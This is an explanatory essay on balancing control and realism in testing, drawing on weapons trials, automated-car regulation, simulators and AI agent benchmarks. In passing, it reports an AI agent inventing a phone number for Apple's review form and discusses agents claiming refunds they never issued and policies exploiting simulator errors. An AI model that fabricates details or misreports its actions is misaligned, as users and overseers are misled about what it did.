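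Tests labelled "operational" aren't always realistic, though. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined the operational tests of six weapon systems and found them inadequate. The Defense Department often changed test plans after approving them, in ways that reduced realism and favoured the system under test. The troops knew the test range, so they experienced too little of the stress of combat. Some of the pressure to simplify the tests came from people who wanted the systems to pass, and I see no reason to think AI developers are free of that pressure.

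The same division fits AI fairly well. A benchmark resembles a developmental test, and observing a nurse use a chatbot on a busy ward resembles an operational one. In a 2023 report on testing AI for the US Air Force, the National Academies called for testing to continue after a system enters service, since its software and the data it processes keep changing. A tank changes little for years after passing its operational test, while an AI product may get a new model every few months.

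### What benchmarks leave out

Burton's complaint also appears in much of the recent writing on AI evaluation, where the component is the model. A benchmark tests the model, but the harm or benefit often depends on what people do with its answer.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, give the example of computer code that works, and so passes a benchmark that runs it, but that users often misunderstand and misapply. They cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. They also argue that some harms appear only after release, as with medicines. Reports to an American database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17.

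Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”* that workflow is a large part of what benchmarks miss. A doctor may treat a model's diagnosis as one piece of evidence among many, or as a draft to approve. If the model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, a doctor who weighs its diagnosis against other evidence might catch eight of the errors, while a tired colleague who approves drafts might catch two. The model's benchmark score is 90% in both cases, but four times as many errors get past the second doctor. Jabbour and colleagues suggest measuring patients' outcomes as well as accuracy, and running shadowing studies, in which evaluators see the model's output in a real workflow but nobody acts on it. Shadowing protects patients, but it can't show how doctors would have responded to the output.

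Other effects take time to build up. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, distinguish a system's first-order effects, such as an inaccurate answer, from second-order effects, such as changes in how people work. Most benchmarks for generative AI score one question and one answer at a time, so they can't detect when a user gradually stops checking the answers. Schwartz and colleagues propose field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks, with random assignment and blinding to limit bias. They concede that people commonly see such work as slow and expensive.

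The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, aims to test AI realistically on a large scale. In the design described in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), panels of thousands of people would work through realistic scenarios with commercial AI systems, using them as they normally would, and report what happened. FRAME would log whether they used the AI's answer, overrode it or went back to their old way of working. It would also run scripted chatbot sessions through the same scenarios without people, and score both sets of records with the same rubrics. A transport company could then compare the two to see which steps in rerouting passengers can run automatically and which still need a dispatcher.

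Schwartz and Waters use the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt their work. Their main complaint is that benchmarks treat this variety as noise to remove, much as a laboratory testing fridges removes variation in room temperature.

FRAME is still a proposal, and Schwartz and Waters report no trial results. It is less realistic than its name suggests, because panellists work on stand-in scenarios and have less to lose than a dispatcher with stranded passengers. Their reports may be unreliable, as householders' estimates of door openings were in the fridge study, although the session logs should help. Civitaas Insights, the firm where Schwartz and Waters work, manages FRAME, and sponsors pay for the trials, though Schwartz and Waters say that sponsors have no control over methods or publication.

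### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a realistic test on a very small scale in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, with $3,000 of model usage, further computing power and access to the open web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the resulting papers as they would a conference submission.

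The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Without help, the agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. A benchmark that scored those steps would have recorded a success. But the agents failed to judge which experiments were worth running. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within hours, based on results from small or artificial datasets, and when AI reviewers criticised the drafts, they mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the usage budget unused.

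Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Ten correctly predicted the main failure, that the agent would take shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected it to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The test corrected expert opinion mostly by showing that the agents were better engineers than people thought.

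The test and its grading have weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to write a paper and could not abstain, which may have pushed one of them into writing up a negative result. Nobody gave a human team the same six days, so the scores don't measure how far the agents fell short of people under the same limits.

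The test is also hard to repeat on the same question. One of the original papers is now public, so an agent with web access could find the answer. Kirgis and colleagues call their method repeatable because other unpublished papers can replace it. This repeats the procedure but changes the task, so a later agent might score higher because its question was easier.

### Few runs and tangled causes

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) state the main objection to such tests in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Many consist of a single run, other teams can't reproduce them cleanly, and the variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents. The researchers accept that these tests cannot rank models, but argue that they give early warning of new abilities and reveal things that automated scoring misses.

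Researchers who argue for realistic tests asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The test cost $1,000, of which $25 went on writing the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. A coding benchmark would not have included the form, and an automated check might well have accepted any number in the right format.

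Finding a failure is easier than explaining it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading the log of what an agent did, because a pass or fail result doesn't show why the agent succeeded or failed. But a long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and people reading the logs may mainly notice the failures they expect.

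A second run under different conditions can also narrow down the cause of a failure. In the research test, a bug in the harness forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five times, yet their papers were similarly poor, so the bug was probably not the main problem. The team then gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw many of the same failures. This makes it unlikely that a single model or harness caused them, but both setups had the same time limit and requirement to write a paper, which could still have contributed. The new agent also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, while the earlier ones had left most of theirs unspent. Kirgis and colleagues count both as poor management of resources, though a developer would need to fix them in opposite ways.

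The case for realistic tests is strongest when a test reveals a failure, since one invented phone number is enough to show that an agent will sometimes invent one. A few runs without a failure are much weaker evidence that the agent is reliable, just as a short drive without trouble is weak evidence that engineers have fixed an occasional fault in a car.

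## The case for combining several kinds of test

Supporters of combined testing argue that control and realism conflict often but not always, whereas advocates of repeatable tests and advocates of realistic tests both treat the two as rivals. Where they do conflict, a tester can use several tests so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them.

### Whether the trade-off always holds

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010) pointed out in *Why a Trade-Off?* that social scientists commonly hold two beliefs that are hard to reconcile. One is that researchers can gain external validity only by giving up internal validity, and vice versa. The other is that external validity requires internal validity, since a researcher who hasn't shown that a treatment had an effect has no effect to generalise. If that requirement is strict, loosening an experiment's controls can't make its result apply more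 widely. The conflict is milder if validity comes in degrees, because a researcher might accept slightly more doubt about the cause in return for a result that covers more situations.

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller reject the usual explanation of the trade-off, which is that control makes an experiment artificial. They examined several meanings of "artificial" and concluded that none of them produces a trade-off. If people behave oddly because they know a researcher is watching, the results are worse evidence about both the experiment and the world. If sharing tokens in a game is a poor stand-in for trust, the results are harder to generalise, but the causal comparison is no cleaner. When an economist keeps players anonymous, the problem is that she has fixed one condition at one value, and a field researcher who studied only close friends would have the same problem.

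Their main example is a field experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten day-care centres in Haifa, where parents often collected their children late. In the fifth week of a twenty-week study, six of the centres began to fine parents who were ten or more minutes late. More parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine in week seventeen. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that the fine had turned lateness into something parents could buy.

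Moving Gneezy and Rustichini's field experiment into a laboratory would probably have weakened the causal inference, because the study depended on an unspoken understanding between parents and teachers that a laboratory could hardly reproduce. Gneezy and Rustichini were also cautious about generalising, because the result might have depended on details such as the size of the fine. Both points conflict with the standard view that field experiments are weak on causes and strong on generality. A researcher would repeat the experiment with variations, perhaps in another country or with employees who arrive late for work, both to rule out other explanations and to find out whether the result holds elsewhere.

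This is a good argument against a general law, but much of the practical problem remains. Repeating an experiment costs money, and a tester with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to control in each run. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller also say that experiments in behavioural economics rarely aim to predict what will happen in one concrete situation, and they concede that fixing a background condition can cause difficulties for such predictions. An energy label is a prediction of that kind, so testing a refrigerator in a room at 25 °C still involves the trade-off.

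In a survey experiment, Kreps and Roblin (2019), *Survey Format and the Trade-Off Between Internal and External Validity*, found no trade-off where many researchers expected one. They asked 1,400 people whether the United States should attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read a short description that said whether the country was a democracy, some read a mock news story with more background, and the rest read the same background without the news layout. The format made no detectable difference to how well people remembered the type of government or how believable they found the scenario.

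The short description produced a larger effect of government type, but probably because readers made other assumptions about the country. People who read the short version about an autocracy were the least likely to assume that its population was mostly white and Christian, which may explain some of their willingness to attack. The longer texts named the region and described the country's ties with the United States, so readers had less to assume. The extra detail therefore seems to have improved control without making the scenario less believable. However, believability is only a rough substitute for external validity, since people can find a story convincing and still react differently to real news.

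Jiménez-Buedo and a co-author later argued that sorting everything into internal and external validity oversimplifies what experiments show. The older scheme that Campbell helped to develop also included construct validity, which is whether a measurement represents what it is meant to measure. For example, a car that never hits a mannequin in a driving test may still drive unsafely.

### Five kinds of evidence about an automated car

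Regulators of automated cars have gone further than most in combining tests, partly because showing that a car is safe by road driving alone would take an impractical number of miles. In June 2023 the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2023). The method uses a catalogue of driving scenarios and five kinds of evidence. ASAM, an association that writes technical standards for the car industry, lists these in its *Automotive Industry Insights* as simulation, track testing, real-world testing, audit, and monitoring after release. ASAM presents the method as a response to the need to relate each test result to the others.

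Suppose engineers want to know what an automated car does when a child runs out from behind a parked van. In a simulation, they can vary the van's length, the child's speed and the car's speed, run ten thousand combinations overnight, and repeat any of them exactly. But the simulation contains only what its programmers put into it. If they modelled a clean sensor and a dry road, it will not show what happens when mud covers the sensor.

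A track test uses a real car and a mannequin that moves on command. Engineers still control the speeds and positions, and they learn how the car's sensors and tyres perform. However, they can stage far fewer combinations than in a simulation, and a mannequin doesn't hesitate or turn back as a child might.

Tests on public roads involve real children, vans and weather, as well as situations nobody thought of. The engineers choose the route and the time of day but little else. They can't ask a child to run into the road, so they may drive for months without meeting the case they care about, and they can't repeat it when they do.

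An audit examines the company instead of the car. Auditors can find out whether engineers investigate faults, whether they test each software update, and whether anyone has left bad results out of a report. But a well-run company can still make a car with a fault that its procedures don't catch.

Monitoring after release covers the whole fleet in actual use, so it can detect events too rare for any trial. If a fault appears once in a million kilometres, it will occur about twenty times a year in a fleet of a thousand cars that each drive 20,000 km. But the public is exposed to the danger before monitoring reveals it. Monitoring also depends on what the car records, and a near miss that the car did not detect may not be recorded.

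### What the 2026 regulations require

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum adopted two regulations on automated driving systems, which do all the driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, record safety data in each vehicle, and report on performance after release.

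A manufacturer's test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes this as a requirement for validated virtual environments. A company therefore can't rely on a million simulated kilometres without evidence that the simulator is good enough for the purpose. UNECE has also drafted guidance on applying the rules, which covers tests to confirm that a vehicle complies and frameworks for judging simulations.

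All the evidence goes into a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to be sold. Sidley notes that the draft set no single performance figure for every vehicle to meet. Japan's representative told UNECE at a meeting in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks.

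This suits a technology that changes quickly, since a fixed test might be out of date before many cars have taken it. It is also less fair than a common test such as the artificial bird, because two safety cases may rest on different simulators and roads, and someone has to judge whether both are good enough. China's representative said her country's own regulation would add more detailed provisions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA called the rules a beginning and said they should not count as definitive validation of the technology.

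### Standard track tests on a Waymo car

Researchers at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, put an automated car through track tests designed for less capable cars with driver-assistance features such as automatic braking (Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*). The tests came from Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Most of the tests did not produce the emergency that their designers intended.

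In one test, a child-sized mannequin comes out from behind two parked cars. The mannequin needs a run-up to reach the required speed, so it started in view of the Waymo car, which detected it before the parked cars hid it and slowed down. The car also slowed because of the parked cars and, at some sites on the track, because it expected an intersection ahead. The researchers parked two more vehicles next to the first pair and put objects underneath to block the sensors' view. They also covered the signs on the track and deleted the intersection from the car's map.

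Other tests needed similar changes. The researchers hid a cyclist behind a taller vehicle, and put a tall vehicle in front of the Waymo car to block its view of a stopped car further ahead. In a test where another car moves into the Waymo car's lane, they reduced the gap from 7.5 m to as little as 3 m. The Waymo car avoided a collision in every run, with and without the changes.

The extra parked vehicles increased both control and realism, because the test is supposed to represent a child hidden from the car and they ensured that the car's view was blocked. But deleting the intersection made the test less realistic, since a real car would know about the intersection and slow down for it. Schnelle and colleagues warn that a special map for a test track could accidentally make the evaluation unfair, and that someone could use one to tamper with the result.

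The unmodified runs were still useful, because a car that sees a child early and slows down has avoided the danger. They show whether the car gets into this emergency at all, while the modified runs show whether it can get out of one. Schnelle and colleagues say that passing the unmodified tests may create false confidence. A pass could mean only that the car never faced the situation named in the test.

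Other limits came from the equipment. The platform that carried the dummy car could not brake repeatably at more than 0.5 g without damaging its wheels. Because of limits like this, even after the changes, none of the car-to-car tests represented a crash with a high risk of serious injury, although one purpose of such tests is to cover severe crashes.

Waymo has an interest in the conclusion, since the paper recommends the kind of simulation and road testing the company already does and rejects consumer track tests as a basis for judging cars like Waymo's. The paper's account of what went wrong is still specific enough to be convincing. Its proposed alternative is less convincing, because an outside body can repeat a track test more easily than it can check thousands of scenarios in a company's own simulator.

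### Joining a simulator to field results

Track tests are also slow. *Exploring the Practical Limits of Multi-Actor Test Track Evaluations* (Manahan and Forkenbrock, 2020), a presentation for NHTSA, described equipment that could coordinate up to five moving vehicles and pedestrians. Each addition took more preparation, and a collision with a target could greatly reduce the number of runs in a day. NHTSA was still trying to work out the best balance between track tests and simulation. Manahan and Forkenbrock listed validating simulations as one use for the track equipment.

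Engineers check a simulator by running the same event on a track and in the simulator. For example, they record a car braking for a mannequin on the track, recreate the speeds and positions in the simulator, and compare when the car brakes and where it stops. If the simulated car stops two metres too early, they look for the cause, perhaps in the tyre model, adjust the simulator, and repeat the comparison with events they did not use to make the adjustment. They then use the simulator for events that are rare or dangerous on real roads. *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains*, from IAMTS, an international alliance for mobility testing, describes a four-step practice for checking simulations against physical baselines.

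Simulated and real runs can also be combined into one figure:

estimated success in use = average of many simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over *n* paired runs

The last term corrects the simulator's offset. If simulated scores are 10 points too high throughout, the paired runs will differ by 10 points on average, and the correction removes the excess. When there are enough simulated runs to make their own noise negligible, the variance of the estimate is the variance of (real − simulated) divided by *n*.

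Suppose a car handles a certain manoeuvre correctly about half the time, both in reality and in the simulator. A single run, real or simulated, then has a variance of 2,500 squared percentage points. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their difference is 2,500 + 2,500 − 2 × 0.8 × 2,500 = 1,000. With 100 paired runs, the standard error is √(1,000/100), or about 3.2 points. Without the simulator, 100 real runs would give a standard error of 5 points, and it would take 250 to reach 3.2. At a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a variance of 2,500, the same as a real run alone, so the simulator adds nothing. Below 0.5, this way of combining the results is worse than ignoring the simulator.

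This works only if the paired runs are a fair sample of the cases the estimate covers. Engineers can easily collect pairs for ordinary braking, but they want the simulator mostly for cases such as a child in fog, where they have few pairs or none. Applying the correction from ordinary braking to those cases assumes that the simulator makes the same errors in fog. Engineers can test that assumption at a reasonable cost by staging a few foggy encounters on a track, so the track is worth keeping even when most tests run in the simulator.

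### When agreement on past systems misleads

Robot researchers often check simulators by comparing whole systems. They measure how often each of several control programs, called policies, succeeds with real robots and in simulation, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of success rates. SIMPLER, a 2024 set of simulated tasks for robot arms, uses this method. It matches the simulated arm's movements and the look of the scene to real recordings, and also measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. RoboArena, from 2025, uses only real robots. Evaluators at several institutions run two policies on robots of the same type, without knowing which is which, and judge which did better.

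A high correlation between simulated and real results may be due more to wide differences among the policies tested than to the simulator's accuracy. Suppose four policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials, and the simulator's figures are typically off by 5 points at random. The correlation will be about 0.98. If researchers then use the same simulator on four newer policies with real success rates of 77%, 79%, 81% and 83%, its errors will be no larger, but the correlation will fall to about 0.4 and the simulator will often rank the policies in the wrong order.

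The simulator may also make larger errors on a new kind of policy. If it models friction badly, but every old policy picks objects up with a firm grip, the fault may hardly affect the results. A new policy that slides objects across the table depends on friction much more, so its simulated score could be far too high. The risk is greatest for a policy trained in the same simulator, because training may reward it for exploiting the simulator's errors. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists limited simulatability among the constraints that make physical tasks different from work on a computer.

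Something similar happened with the track tests in Waymo's study. Two parked cars hid a mannequin well enough from earlier vehicles, so nobody had needed to specify taller cars. A new kind of system needs at least a few field trials of its own before anyone relies on a correlation from earlier trials.

### Joining the phases of military testing

In American military procurement, contractors test a system before it goes through developmental and operational testing. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that these phases don't together produce a coherent body of evidence. Different organisations run them for different purposes, and the tests differ in fidelity, meaning how accurately they represent the system and its surroundings.

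Updating an AI system can also make results from earlier phases outdated. Seif and colleagues therefore propose combining data and models of different fidelity throughout development and after deployment, and introducing realistic conditions earlier. They illustrate the idea with a computer program that detects enemy targets.

Suppose the testers of such a program have 10,000 labelled photographs, 500 simulated scenes and 12 flights. After an update, they could rerun the photographs and scenes within a day. If the results changed only for vehicles under trees, they could spend the next few flights on wooded areas instead of repeating all 12. That saves money, provided that the photographs and scenes reveal the same changes as the flights. A new fault that appears only when the aircraft vibrates would not show up in the photographs, so a few flights should still cover conditions in which the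 other tests show no change.

Secrecy makes the levels harder to join. If a company keeps its training data from the military, and the military can't share data from its missions, nobody can check whether the company's test images resemble those the program will process in use. Seif and colleagues offer a perspective with one illustration, which leaves open how much their approach would reduce testing in a real programme.

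### Shared blind spots

Combining tests helps less when they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose three tests each have a 20% chance of missing a certain fault. If they miss it independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But suppose all three use the same catalogue of scenarios, and there is a 10% chance that the catalogue omits the situation that triggers the fault. The chance that all three miss it can then be slightly over 10%, more than twelve times as high, even if each test still has a 20% chance of missing it.

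The UN method is open to this objection because so much of its testing is based on scenarios. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), French guidance from DGITM, calls scenarios the basis for the relevance of the tests but does not address how to evaluate whether a set of them is complete. If nobody thought to include a child on a scooter, the simulation and the track test will both leave it out. Engineers who check the simulator against the track will then find that the two agree, which may make them more confident even though the car is no safer.

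A large set of tests can also share a gap. Chen and colleagues examined 64 benchmarks for agents and robots and found that only five explicitly tested whether a system could anticipate the effects of its actions, and only three tested whether it could verify the outcome. Testing a robot on sixty of these benchmarks could still reveal little about whether it notices that it has dropped a cup.

The best answer to the objection is to choose tests that are likely to fail for different reasons, even if some of them are poor tests on their own. Road driving is a noisy way to measure safety, but its scenarios don't come from the catalogue, so a few thousand kilometres may expose an omission that another million simulated runs would repeat. European regulators apply the same principle by pairing a laboratory emissions test with a road test. Monitoring after release adds situations the test drivers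 never met, and an outside auditor may question an assumption that everyone in the company shares.

The people who choose the evidence must also be independent. A manufacturer with five kinds of test and no fixed pass mark can emphasize the results that look best, much as the Army's early tests made the Bradley look less vulnerable than it was. If road trials show more hard braking than the simulator predicted, an honest safety case has to explain the difference, because averaging the two results would hide the most useful finding from the road trials.

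## How each design choice in an AI evaluation shifts the balance

Car regulators combine whole tests, but the designer of an AI evaluation can also mix control and realism within a single test. The tasks, environment, harness, users, scoring rule and number of runs are separate choices, and the designer can fix some and let others vary.

An online shop that wants an AI agent to handle refund requests might test it in three stages. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and pass difficult cases to an employee. The shop first gives the agent saved transcripts that stop where it must decide what to do. Then the shop lets the agent talk to a simulated customer and work on a copy of the shop's database. Finally, it runs a supervised pilot with real customers, in which an employee approves each refund before any money moves.

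### Tasks

The shop's staff can write test requests themselves or take them from the shop's records. If they write them, they can cover every rule in the refund policy, and they know the right answer to each request. Real requests include problems the staff wouldn't have thought of, but someone has to remove personal details and decide what the agent should have done. Both kinds are equally repeatable once saved, but real requests go out of date. If the shop starts selling furniture, last year's requests won't include complaints about a sofa that doesn't fit through the door, and adding new requests makes this year's score hard to compare with last year's.

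Having a language model write the requests is cheaper, but they often don't sound like real users. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of realism. A request has content realism if real users would bring that situation and information to the system. It has stylistic realism if its phrasing, tone and length match the way they write. "I wish to request reimbursement for a kettle that exhibits intermittent leakage" has realistic content in an unrealistic style. "hi can i get money back on a kettle im buying next year" has a realistic style, but hardly any customer would ask for that. An unrealistic style may make a request easier to understand than a real one, and unrealistic content tests the agent on decisions it will rarely face.

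Truong and colleagues worked with social workers in American schools who ask chatbots for questions to discuss with teachers. The social workers helped to fill in a template stating who uses the chatbot, what a good answer does, and what varies between requests. A language model then generated test requests from the template. To score content realism, the researchers convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance *d* between the generated requests and a set of example requests from users:

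content realism = 1 − (*d* − *d*_near) / (*d*_far − *d*_near)

Here *d*_near is the typical distance between two random resamples of the examples, and *d*_far is the distance from the examples to random points. If *d*_near is 0.2, *d*_far is 1.0 and *d* is 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The style score is 1/(1 + average distance), with distances measured using a model trained to represent style.

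Six social workers who reviewed small samples found the requests from this method more realistic than those from a simpler one. However, both scores measure resemblance to the examples, so their value depends on how realistic the examples are. In an earlier study, the social workers designed 16 prompts in workshops, where people may write more carefully than they do at the end of a school day.

How a designer selects tasks matters as much as where the tasks come from. For *ClawProBench*, Xiao (2026) built a fixed set of 68 office-style tasks by trying candidates on six models. He favoured tasks on which the models' results differed, and revised or removed those that were ambiguous, noisy or too easy. This makes the set better at separating agents, but Xiao says it is not a probability sample of workplace requests. If the refund shop's test left out every request that all agents handle correctly,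 it would omit most of the shop's ordinary business, and the score would understate how well an agent does there.

### Environment

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions with short answers that an agent can find only by persistent searching. The agent uses the live web, which *CAFE* (2026) describes as realistic but hard to control or reproduce. If one agent scores 48% in March and another scores 52% in June, the second may be better, or the search engine may have improved, or someone may have posted an answer online.

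*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) takes its questions from BrowseComp but replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents. According to *CORE* (2026), the benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents. The collection includes documents that people have confirmed support the answers, and others that look relevant but don't help. Because every agent can use the same search tool on the same documents, a tester can change the search tool while keeping the same model and see how much each contributes to the score. On the live web, the tester can compare complete products on a given day but can't easily separate the effects of their parts.

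The fixed collection also makes the search less like real research. It was built to contain the documents an agent needs, and the agent never encounters a dead link or a site that blocks it. The collection is also far smaller than the web. *CORE* includes a version that uses BrowseComp-Plus questions with about 553 million documents gathered independently of the benchmark, which makes the search larger while keeping it the same for every agent. Giving agents the same search tool is not enough to keep the search the same because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the tool can return different pages on different days.

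A date limit is another compromise between realism and repeatability. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tests AI research assistants on more than 2,400 problems, many of which come from requests that people made to a working product. The agents search a large collection of scientific papers, but the search tool hides papers published after a set date, such as 1 June 2025 for one group of tasks. Evaluators can therefore ask a user's real question again a year later without new papers changing the answer.

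A saved collection of documents works for reading but not for actions such as placing an order. WebArena supports actions by running functional copies of websites, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site, on the tester's own computers. The agent can log in, click buttons and change records as it would on a real site. After the run, the tester restores the saved state, so the next agent finds the same products and messages. The refund shop's copied database likewise records the agent's refund of order 4417 until a reset removes it. But the copied payment system won't fail on a busy Saturday, as a real one might, unless someone programs it to.

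Even a copy can change if it downloads software each time it starts. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, lists this drift among the defects that benchmarks accumulate. Its audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, found defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents (a rank correlation of 0.958). The defects could therefore have badly misled a company that wanted to know how often an agent would succeed, though they mattered little for choosing the best one.

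### Harness

On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

The two harnesses differ in what information they keep for the model. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations so that the model can continue them.

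ARC Prize now reports both scores for Astra. The 62.7% was measured with the same minimal interface that other companies' models use, so it can be compared with their scores. The 99.9% shows how well Astra plays with its developer's own memory features.

The headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at the maximum setting and 98.0% at the low setting, so a tester who used only that adapter would have concluded that extra reasoning hardly matters in these games. In the other setup, Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting and 17.5% at the low setting. The 99.9% run, which had more memory, also cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 versus $26,098).

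People soon compared scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread was between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had itself published this comparison. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol did much better with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations.

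Both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses are controlled, and the Provider Adapter is more realistic only in that it resembles how some customers will run the model. The games are equally artificial in both. For the refund agent, the realistic choice is the software the shop will use, with its own prompts, tools and memory. Smaller differences between harnesses can matter too. Xiao ran the same models in three agent programs, and the number of tasks one model passed on all three attempts differed by as many as 13 out of 68.

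### Users

Because the transcript test has no live user, every agent reads the same words and the test is easy to repeat. But if a good employee in the transcript already asked for the order number and a photograph of the damage, the test doesn't measure whether the agent would have thought to ask for them.

A scripted customer sends prepared replies in a fixed order. The agent now has to hold a conversation, but the script can't respond sensibly to an unexpected question. If the agent asks whether the kettle is still under warranty, the customer might reply "It's order 4417" because that line comes next. Scripts work best when the agent has only one reasonable question to ask next.

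A simulated customer is a language model playing a part from hidden instructions. The instructions might say that the customer bought a kettle 40 days ago, is annoyed that it leaks, and won't mention the date unless asked. The model can answer whatever the agent says. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's government AI safety institute, recommends varying the users' characters, including malicious ones, and testing both direct and implied requests.

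Simulated customers add variation. Two agents may start from the same request, but the simulator replies to what each one says, so their conversations differ by the third message. This weakens the pairing that makes comparisons efficient. The tester also has to keep the same version of the simulator, since a more patient one could raise every agent's score. Simulated customers also may not behave like real ones, and there is enough evidence of this problem to treat it separately.

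Testing with real people removes doubt about whether the users are realistic, at least if they are the shop's own customers with their own money at stake. But the tester can't ask them to have the same conversation again with a second agent as if the first conversation had never happened.

### Scoring

For refunds, an automatic check can compare the database with the correct result to establish whether the agent refunded the right order, by the right amount, exactly once. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, note that τ-bench, a benchmark of agents that talk to users and work through tools, checks the final state in this way and repeats its trials. The check gives the same result each time it reads the same record, but it can't detect that the agent was rude unless someone writes a rule for that.

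A language model can judge the conversation as well as the record, for example whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. Singapore AISI warns that such judges can be inconsistent from run to run and may share the biases of the system they are judging. It considers human evaluation the most reliable method but says it doesn't scale easily. Experts can disagree too, so the shop might ask two supervisors to score the same fifty conversations before relying on either. It usually makes sense to check the money automatically, have a model read every conversation, and have a supervisor read a sample.

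The check should also compare what the agent did with what it claimed. A customer who is told "I've refunded you" but receives nothing has a worse experience than one who is refused a refund, and a judge that reads only the conversation could not detect that the refund was never issued.

An agent's score can stay the same across repeated runs even when its behaviour changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes tests in which different courses of action received the same score because the scoring program looked only at the final result. The close agreement between repeats showed only that the scoring was stable. Similarly, if the refund agent reaches the right result in three runs but opens another customer's order during one of them, the database check still passes all three.

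Xiao's scoring rule counts the process as well as the result:

score = *G* × (0.65*C* + 0.35*P*) × (1 − *E*)

*C* is the share of points for a correct result, *P* measures how well the agent went about the task, and *E* is a penalty for unnecessary steps. *G* lowers the score for a safety violation, however good the result. A safe and efficient run with a perfect result but no credit for process scores 0.65. The weights are a judgment. When Xiao changed them to 50/50, the overall order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.96), but at least one of the 39 entries moved 14 places.

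### Why identical runs differ

Designers can build a test environment that repeats exactly. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests agents that manage simulated greenhouses. When Ding and Feng replayed 12 simulations, each a year long, on another computer using the model's recorded replies, every result matched to the last bit. Asking the model for new replies would have reintroduced variation.

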